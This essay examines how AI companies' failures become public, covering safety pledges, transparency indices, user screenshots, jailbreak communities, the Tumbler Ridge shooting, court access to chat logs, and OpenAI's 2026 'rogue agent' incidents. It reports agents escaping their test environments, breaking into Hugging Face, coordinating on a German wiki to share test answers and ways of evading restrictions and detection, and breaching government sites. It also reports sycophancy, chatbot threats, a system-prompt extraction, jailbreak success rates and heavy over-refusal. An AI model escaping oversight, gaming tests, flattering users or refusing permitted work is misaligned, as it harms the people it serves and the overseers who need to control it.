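Companies have said openly that competitors' behaviour affects their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, found that by mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the system of voluntary pledges is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

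But companies do not always give in to this pressure. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI disclosed this failure even though no outsider could have tested the model.

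OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is less surprising given that California's attorney general had opened an investigation of the company that same month, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would then have been unusually risky, and a company also gains more from being seen to hold back when regulators are watching it.

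### Do listed companies document more?

Publicly traded companies have lawyers and investors who expect careful disclosure, so they might also document their models better. Two indices provide a rough test of this.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, on subjects such as training data, risks and the effects of their models. The 13 companies scored averaged 41 points, down 17 from the year before. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones. A better sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

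The AI Safety Index is more directly about safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, the same grade as in the previous edition. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind stayed at C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. Of the index's six parts, information sharing comes closest to measuring documentation.

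The averages below group the companies by whether they or their parent had publicly traded shares at the time. The transparency scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In the AI Safety Index, an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. xAI counts as private in both indexes because its parent listed only in June 2026.

| Measure | Listed companies | Private companies |
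|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, out of 100 | 46 (5 companies) | 37 (8 companies) |
| Transparency index without IBM | 34 (4 companies) | 37 (8 companies) |
| AI Safety Index, overall | 1.27 (4 companies) | 1.28 (5 companies) |
| AI Safety Index, information sharing | 1.5 (4 companies) | 1.7 (5 companies) |

Listed companies seem more transparent in the first row only because IBM scored 95. Without IBM, private companies score slightly higher, so the comparison can't show whether listing helps. Scores also vary much more within each group than between the groups. Among private companies, for example, Anthropic scored 46 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14.

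Other explanations fit the scores at least as well. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than others, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the index team, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. The wide spread of scores partly supports this, but IBM and xAI face different incentives, which could also explain some of the spread.

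The indices also measure things other than candour about failures. A company can earn transparency points by describing its training data while saying nothing about a security breach. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives credit under information sharing for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the grade partly reflects agreement with the institute's politics. In a year or two, researchers may be able to make a more useful comparison between Anthropic's scores before and after its listing in November 2026.

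### When rivals find the failures

Competition can also expose failures, because other companies have good reasons to test a model and publish the results. Nine days after GPT-4.1's release, TechCrunch reported that SplxAI, a startup that sells security testing for AI, had run about 1,000 simulated cases and found that the model strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o. This gave customers some independent safety results three weeks before OpenAI published its own scores.

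Direct competitors have also tested each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of one such exercise. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card more than four months earlier, and Anthropic's results included some of the information such a card might have contained.

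Researchers at rival companies also publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. xAI published the report, a model card, about five weeks later. The criticism may have contributed to this, but xAI might have been preparing the card anyway.

Scrutiny by rivals has gaps. Rivals usually get access only after launch, so users may encounter a failure first, as they did with an April 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered them excessively. Companies can also restrict what competitors do with their models. The month the joint results appeared, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. Two companies that test each other may also soften their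 findings if each expects the other to publish next. And a rival can't examine a model that its developer uses only internally, or read the logs of what a released model has done for its users.

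## What users can expose and what only company logs show

Hundreds of millions of people talk to ChatGPT every week, and any of them can post its replies online, so OpenAI can't hide a failure that most users see. But each user sees only their own conversations. A failure that affects one user in a thousand, or that users don't recognise, can appear in the company's usage logs for months without anyone outside the company suspecting it.

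### The flattering update

OpenAI began sending an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that many users shared screenshots of such responses. In one popular screenshot the model praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, and in another it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. On Sunday Sam Altman admitted on X that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

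OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed much more. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it now called "the wrong call". It had no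 test for sycophancy that could block a launch, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

Users could prove that the model flattered them, but not that testers had hesitated before the launch, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. The launch was not concealment, because testers felt that something was off but OpenAI did not yet know of a failure. It told the public within about a day of finding out. It also promised to let testers' doubts block future launches even when metrics look good, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

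A slower problem had attracted much less attention than the sudden change in the screenshots. In March 2025, weeks before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. People who enjoy such conversations have no reason to post them as complaints.

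The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm.

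### Bing and Grok

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, and they were soon posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. On 15 February Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The next day the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Microsoft responded quickly to the publicity, but a user in India had complained about the chatbot's behaviour on the company's own support forum in November 2022, and hardly anybody noticed the complaint until after the launch.

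xAI's Grok answers people publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, so its failures need no screenshots. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok's written replies the same day. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had revived old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Outsiders could check only part of this. xAI had been publishing Grok's standing instructions since May, so readers could see that it had recently added, and then removed, a line about politically incorrect claims. They could not see the code that xAI blamed.

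xAI acted more slowly a few months later. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the resulting images in public replies. Some of them showed children. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said that day that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, and suggested that any unexpected results would come from users manipulating its prompts.

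The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk's statement could still be literally true, since an image can be sexualised without showing a naked person. But the estimate made it hard to blame a few manipulative users. The group could make this estimate only because Grok had posted its images publicly. If people had created the same images in a private app, only xAI could have counted them.

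### How much a screenshot proves

A screenshot is weak evidence by itself. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result. A genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a villain. Even a complete, unedited record may show a fluke, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question harmlessly the next time.

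In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a Michigan student who was asking it about homework to "please die". The student could share the whole conversation through a link to Google's own site, so there was little doubt that it was real. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had taken steps to prevent similar ones. The reply may well have been a fluke, but nobody outside Google could find out how often Gemini wrote such things.

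Jailbreak communities make it harder for a company to dismiss a failure as a one-off. Their members look for prompts that make models break their rules and post them on sites such as Reddit and Discord, where others can try to reproduce the result. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2024), collected 1,405 such prompts from 131 communities over about a year. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

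Users also uncover things that companies meant to keep private. Within days of the Bing chatbot's launch, a student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its hidden instructions, and Microsoft confirmed they were genuine.

Jailbreakers show how a model behaves under attack, though, which may be very different from how it responds to ordinary users. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that these did not reflect ordinary use, saying the Times had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. The newspaper said it had simply been looking for evidence of copying. Only OpenAI's logs could show how often ordinary users had received such replies.

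### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made this public on 20 February, and OpenAI confirmed it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) appeared the same evening.

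The Journal's sources said Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time.

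People disagree about who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the company's investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. The lawyers based at least part of their allegation on "information and belief", which means they have not yet proved it. OpenAI's internal messages would probably show who made the decision.

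It is unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, although British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that it could have. According to the Journal, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They would therefore have had more reason than OpenAI to take a warning seriously.

After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). But its representatives did not mention the flagged chats when they met provincial officials the day after the shooting, according to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter, Fortune (2026) reported.

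O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return. It had also loosened its rule so that staff could refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

O'Leary dated the looser rule to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that OpenAI would not give the exact date. If OpenAI loosened the rule in, say, October 2025, it had about four months before the shooting when reviewing old bans might have led it to call the police. Altman agreed to such a review only after the attack.

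The decision not to call the police was a judgement about a user, and OpenAI says it followed its own rule. If so, the decision was not a failure as defined at the start, however bad it looks now, and keeping quiet about it was not concealing a failure. That reasoning does not cover the replies ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had named her. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia asked for her chat records and OpenAI refused. The refusal was consistent with OpenAI's published policy (OpenAI, 2026), which lets it give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency.

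The first public description of the chats appeared on 24 September in Mother Jones, whose reporter, Mark Follman, had seen large parts of them. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman found that ChatGPT sometimes refused or pushed back, but also produced violent scenarios and estimated how many people an attacker might hit. If his reporting is accurate, a model behaved harmfully, OpenAI had the evidence, and the families waited more than seven months to learn of it from a magazine. That comes much closer to concealment than the silence of June 2025, though OpenAI did share the second ChatGPT account with the police.

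Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company did not answer. If the systems had flagged it and nobody had read the flag, this would be an especially painful case of failing to discover a problem.

About a dozen employees took part in the debate, and none is known to have spoken publicly about it before the attack. Ten days after the attack, the story was in the newspapers. A banned account draws little press interest until its owner kills someone, so insiders can become much more likely to leak once the harm is visible, which is too late to help the victims.

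### Rates that only the company can count

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations, and an update doubles the rate to one in 5,000. Someone who has 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing a dangerous reply with the old version, and about an 82% chance with the new one. Most heavy users would notice nothing before or after the update. A company that handles 100 million conversations a day would see the daily number of dangerous replies rise from 10,000 to 20,000, if it knew which replies to count.

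OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave some figures of this kind as percentages of ChatGPT's weekly users. TechBriefly (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
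| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since plenty of people are in distress for other reasons. But they are far larger than what outsiders had found. By November 2025, The New York Times had uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

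OpenAI warned that its estimates could change a lot as its methods improved. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users show a sign of such a condition, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 720,000 real cases and raise about 800,000 false alarms. The company would report a rate of 0.19%, almost twice the true one. A detector that missed most real cases could instead make the rate look too low.

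The figures also leave out the most important number, how many of these people got a harmful reply. OpenAI estimated that it had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not give the starting rate. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, and 10% of these conversations went wrong before the improvement, 42,000 a week would still go wrong after it. If 1% went wrong before, the number would be 4,200. Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in The New York Times that the company had not compared its prevalence figures with those of earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem was growing.

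To check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress, outsiders would need to draw their own random sample from the logs, and OpenAI has not announced that anyone has done so. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists rated over 1,800 of its models' replies, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time. But as OpenAI describes it, the clinicians' work concerned definitions and the quality of replies, not the number of users in distress. The estimates still deserve some trust because they embarrassed OpenAI.

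Logs are not enough by themselves, either. OpenAI has acknowledged that warning signs can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

### How courts have opened the logs

The largest disclosure so far came from the New York Times's copyright case. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, which it had to do until September. In November she ordered it to give the newspapers suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

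A sample of that size would be very useful for studying safety. If a certain failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the 20 million conversations should include about 200 examples. But the newspapers' lawyers and experts are looking for copied articles, and the court's confidentiality order stops them from publishing whatever else they find.

Families have sometimes had the evidence from the start. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August, and on the same day the company admitted that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked because they rated its severity too low. In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively. It filed fuller transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had urged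 Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, which is a good reason for a court to see all of the conversations.

People harmed by a chatbot's user have a harder time getting the chats than the user does, because they don't have the user's password. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT supported his paranoid beliefs. Her estate sued OpenAI in December and accused the company of refusing to hand over the complete chats.

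The Tumbler Ridge families were in the same position. OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected these arguments and ordered most of the chats released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making weapons will stay sealed for now, as the victims' lawyers had requested.

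By September 2026 more than 30 lawsuits had accused AI companies of contributing to suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users or the people around them, according to a count NPR made before the 30 new Tumbler Ridge cases. State attorneys general can also demand records, and Fortune reported in June that several were investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users. But people can sue only after someone has noticed a harm and linked it to a chatbot. Lawsuits are also slow, and a company can often settle before the logs become public. Because only the worst conversations lead to lawsuits, they are a poor measure of how often harm occurs.

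### The case against wider access

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and many would stop if they expected researchers or police to read their conversations. Some already object to existing access. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it let outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent.

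Removing names doesn't fully protect people. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters quickly identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot usually contains far more personal detail than a list of searches.

Reporting more users to the police can also harm innocent people. Suppose that 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a very accurate system flags all of them along with one in every 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 8,080 names, and 99% of them would belong to people who were planning nothing. Some would be novelists, and others would be ill and badly frightened by a visit from armed officers. After Tumbler Ridge, the law professor Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should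 ask AI companies for more transparency instead of more reports to the police.

These arguments are strong against opening everyone's chats to the public or the police, but much weaker against supervised access. A regulator could let a few outside researchers analyse a random sample on the company's computers and publish only totals. Companies have already given the evaluator METR some transcripts. Who is asking for privacy also matters. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI invoked a dead user's privacy to withhold conversations that could damage its defence, while the victims and the province wanted most of them released.

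### What companies publish voluntarily

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 organisations that provide AI models. The nonprofit, which works with AI companies and civil-society groups, found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing information on usage but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The others had made limited progress on incidents.

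Companies have the technical means to close this gap. Partnership on AI notes that companies that host their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy. A company that can count how many conversations are about cooking could also try to count how many contain dangerous medical advice. But the count of bad advice could harm the company in a way the cooking count wouldn't, because it could end up in a lawsuit.

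Some companies report security incidents voluntarily, because a warning helps others defend themselves against the same attackers. Partnership on AI found that these companies often overlook broader harms to users and collect feedback on security risks more readily than on other safety concerns.

Child sexual abuse material is the main misuse for which figures exist. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it. In the same period OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests. Those figures cover only requests from governments, not how often OpenAI warned the police about a user on its own initiative, which is the number people in Tumbler Ridge might most want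 to know.

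## How OpenAI's rogue agent incidents of 2026 became public

Outsiders see even less of a company's internal tests than of its users' chats. But in the spring and summer of 2026, some agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered or misused other people's computer systems. The agents left traces on those systems, so OpenAI was no longer the only one with evidence of the incidents.

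| Became public | Failure | Who found it | Who published it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | OpenAI | 1 day |
| 28 July | Agents used accounts on other services | OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably 8 days or less |
| 26 August | Warning signs since May | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | About 3 months from the first sighting |
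| 4 September | Agents took over a German wiki | Outside researchers; OpenAI too, according to anonymous sources | The researchers | "Weeks", according to the same sources |
| 23 September | An agent broke into an Australian government site | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | 6 weeks |
| 25 September | Agents used US government sites in unexpected ways | OpenAI and outside researchers | Both | Unknown |

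### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was OpenAI's, but according to the chronology OpenAI published in August, nobody at the company knew that yet.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a test of hacking ability and began shutting the test down within six hours. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its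 own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By its own account, it did not know of that role for the first four of those days. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) says that OpenAI "waited" until then, which comes close to the common charge that OpenAI confessed only once it was caught.

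That account is self-serving, but the agents' activity supports it. They were still running on 19 July, when they took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If OpenAI had known on 17 July what they had done, it would be very unlikely to have let them run for two more days. On present evidence, OpenAI did not discover the break-in until 20 July and then disclosed it promptly. A message from before 20 July linking the agents to Hugging Face would overturn this conclusion, but none has surfaced.

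A weaker version of the charge holds up better, which is that OpenAI's quick confession tells us little about what it does when it could get away with silence. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its files and could probably have identified OpenAI before long. Exposure was almost certain, so hiding its role made no sense.

The tone of the announcement also drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) titled it "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which presents the intruder and the victim as partners. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called it a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second. OpenAI was franker in the text, where it said that its models had caused the break-in.

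### Warnings from May to July

The July announcement left out that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for almost two months. OpenAI described those signs on 26 August in its technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May, agents in training found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. An internal team noticed both late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were passing messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, told the service's developer about a security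 flaw on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. This is odd, because responders had found the board eight days earlier. OpenAI's account could be true if the on-call staff treated the June alarm as a quirk of one test and never passed it on.

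Whether OpenAI knew of a failure in May or only in July depends on which employees' knowledge counts. One team had seen agents both exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident may not have known about either. Nobody is known to have decided to hide anything at this stage. This is best described as an avoidable failure to discover the problem, since OpenAI itself wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The case would be much worse if a record showed that senior executives learned of the May sighting before the tests resumed, because they would then have restarted the tests knowing that agents could get out.

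According to the technical report, agents had also been active on Hugging Face since 13 May, when one used a stranger's exposed credentials to look for a file. On 26 May, others used such credentials to create material there. OpenAI wrote that this activity came from unrelated research and that it had no evidence connecting it with the July break-in. Hugging Face and the owners of the credentials still had a legitimate interest in knowing about it. It is not public when OpenAI told them or when it first linked the activity to its agents.

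OpenAI's handling of the 5 July incident is better described as delayed disclosure. Security staff had formally opened an incident, so they knew about it by the time of OpenAI's 21 July announcement, but the public did not learn of it for another 36 days. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and would have needed some time to work out how the two events were related, but it could still have mentioned that an earlier incident had occurred.

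### The updates of July and August

OpenAI was under pressure to say more. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the break-in, and that the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's collaboration. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that by 25 July he was asking for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

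Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the break-in on 27 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and "a few accounts" during other tests. OpenAI had found these cases in its own review and disclosed them voluntarily and fairly quickly. It named none of the services but said it was notifying their owners.

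OpenAI then discussed the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the technical report three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, released their own review the same day.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers, about 25 years old, that anyone can edit. It was largely inactive until May 2026, when AI agents began using it as a message board. For about two months, they traded answers to a timed test and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. When the moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

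Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They published their report on 4 September. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) lists Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen as their co-authors. Seetharaman and Satter, who saw the report in advance, wrote the fullest news account, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which gives the number of edits as more than 15,000. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the number of posts at about 18,000.

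The researchers had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. About half used names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both are weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name and Microsoft has many customers. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly after the agents' activity, which was the best clue. Two people familiar with the matter also confirmed to Seetharaman and Satter that the agents were linked to OpenAI.

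The same two people said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the researchers discovered a failure that OpenAI had already found and not disclosed.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The two were probably unrelated. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers also thought the two groups of agents were separate, because those on the wiki had permission to use the web and those that attacked Hugging Face did not.

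The second half is weaker, because OpenAI's July update on Hugging Face had mentioned accounts that agents used in other tests, and its technical report described the May activity on Hugging Face's platform even though OpenAI considered that activity unrelated to the break-in. OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki too. It could also have published a separate notice or written to the site's operator.

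On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its summary that agents had sometimes left notes in an external system, which other agents then used to collaborate. But it illustrated this with a made-up address on its own website, and did not name any affected site or mention that volunteers in Germany had been cleaning up after the agents.

By 10 September, six independent investigations had identified more than ten further websites that the agents had used to communicate, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). Using the sites to communicate did not amount to hacking, but on DseWiki the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik considered this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

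Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting site owners. Leitner said that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. The harm was small compared with the Hugging Face break-in, but the operator, as a victim, had an obvious right to know who was responsible.

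Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the story came out that its incident reporting needed to improve. OpenAI was acknowledging a delay in reporting and did not admit to concealment.

The wiki is the strongest case of alleged concealment among these incidents. OpenAI didn't need a complete investigation to tell one website's operator that its agents had probably written the strange messages. But the claim that OpenAI knew for weeks comes from two anonymous people, and even they may not know what executives planned to do. A draft notice written before journalists started asking questions would make this a case of delay, while an instruction to leave the wiki out of the August report so that nobody would hear of it would establish concealment. The site's server logs might also show when OpenAI's employees began visiting.

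### The dispute over OpenAI's inquiry

Seetharaman and Satter's second allegation had more sources. Four people familiar with the matter told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity that included the wiki, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The four people had described something slightly different, which was resistance to widening the inquiry. The denial also does not cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team.

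Both sides could be sincere. Outside lawyers played a large part in the Hugging Face inquiry, and OpenAI hired experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help them. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits. It also gives lawyers a say in what investigators examine and write down. A lawyer who tells an investigator to finish the Hugging Face work first may see this as keeping the project under control, while the investigator takes it as a refusal.

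If lawyers did block a wider search, the right name for it would be non-discovery by choice, not concealment.

The strongest evidence against the allegation is that OpenAI did search widely at some point. Its security team reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had found a break-in at an Australian government site by mid-August. Any resistance did not stop that search, but dated messages between the investigators and the lawyers would show whether resistance delayed or narrowed it. California's lawsuit over the agents' attack might make some of these messages public, but OpenAI could withhold any that contain legal advice.

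### The Medicare portal

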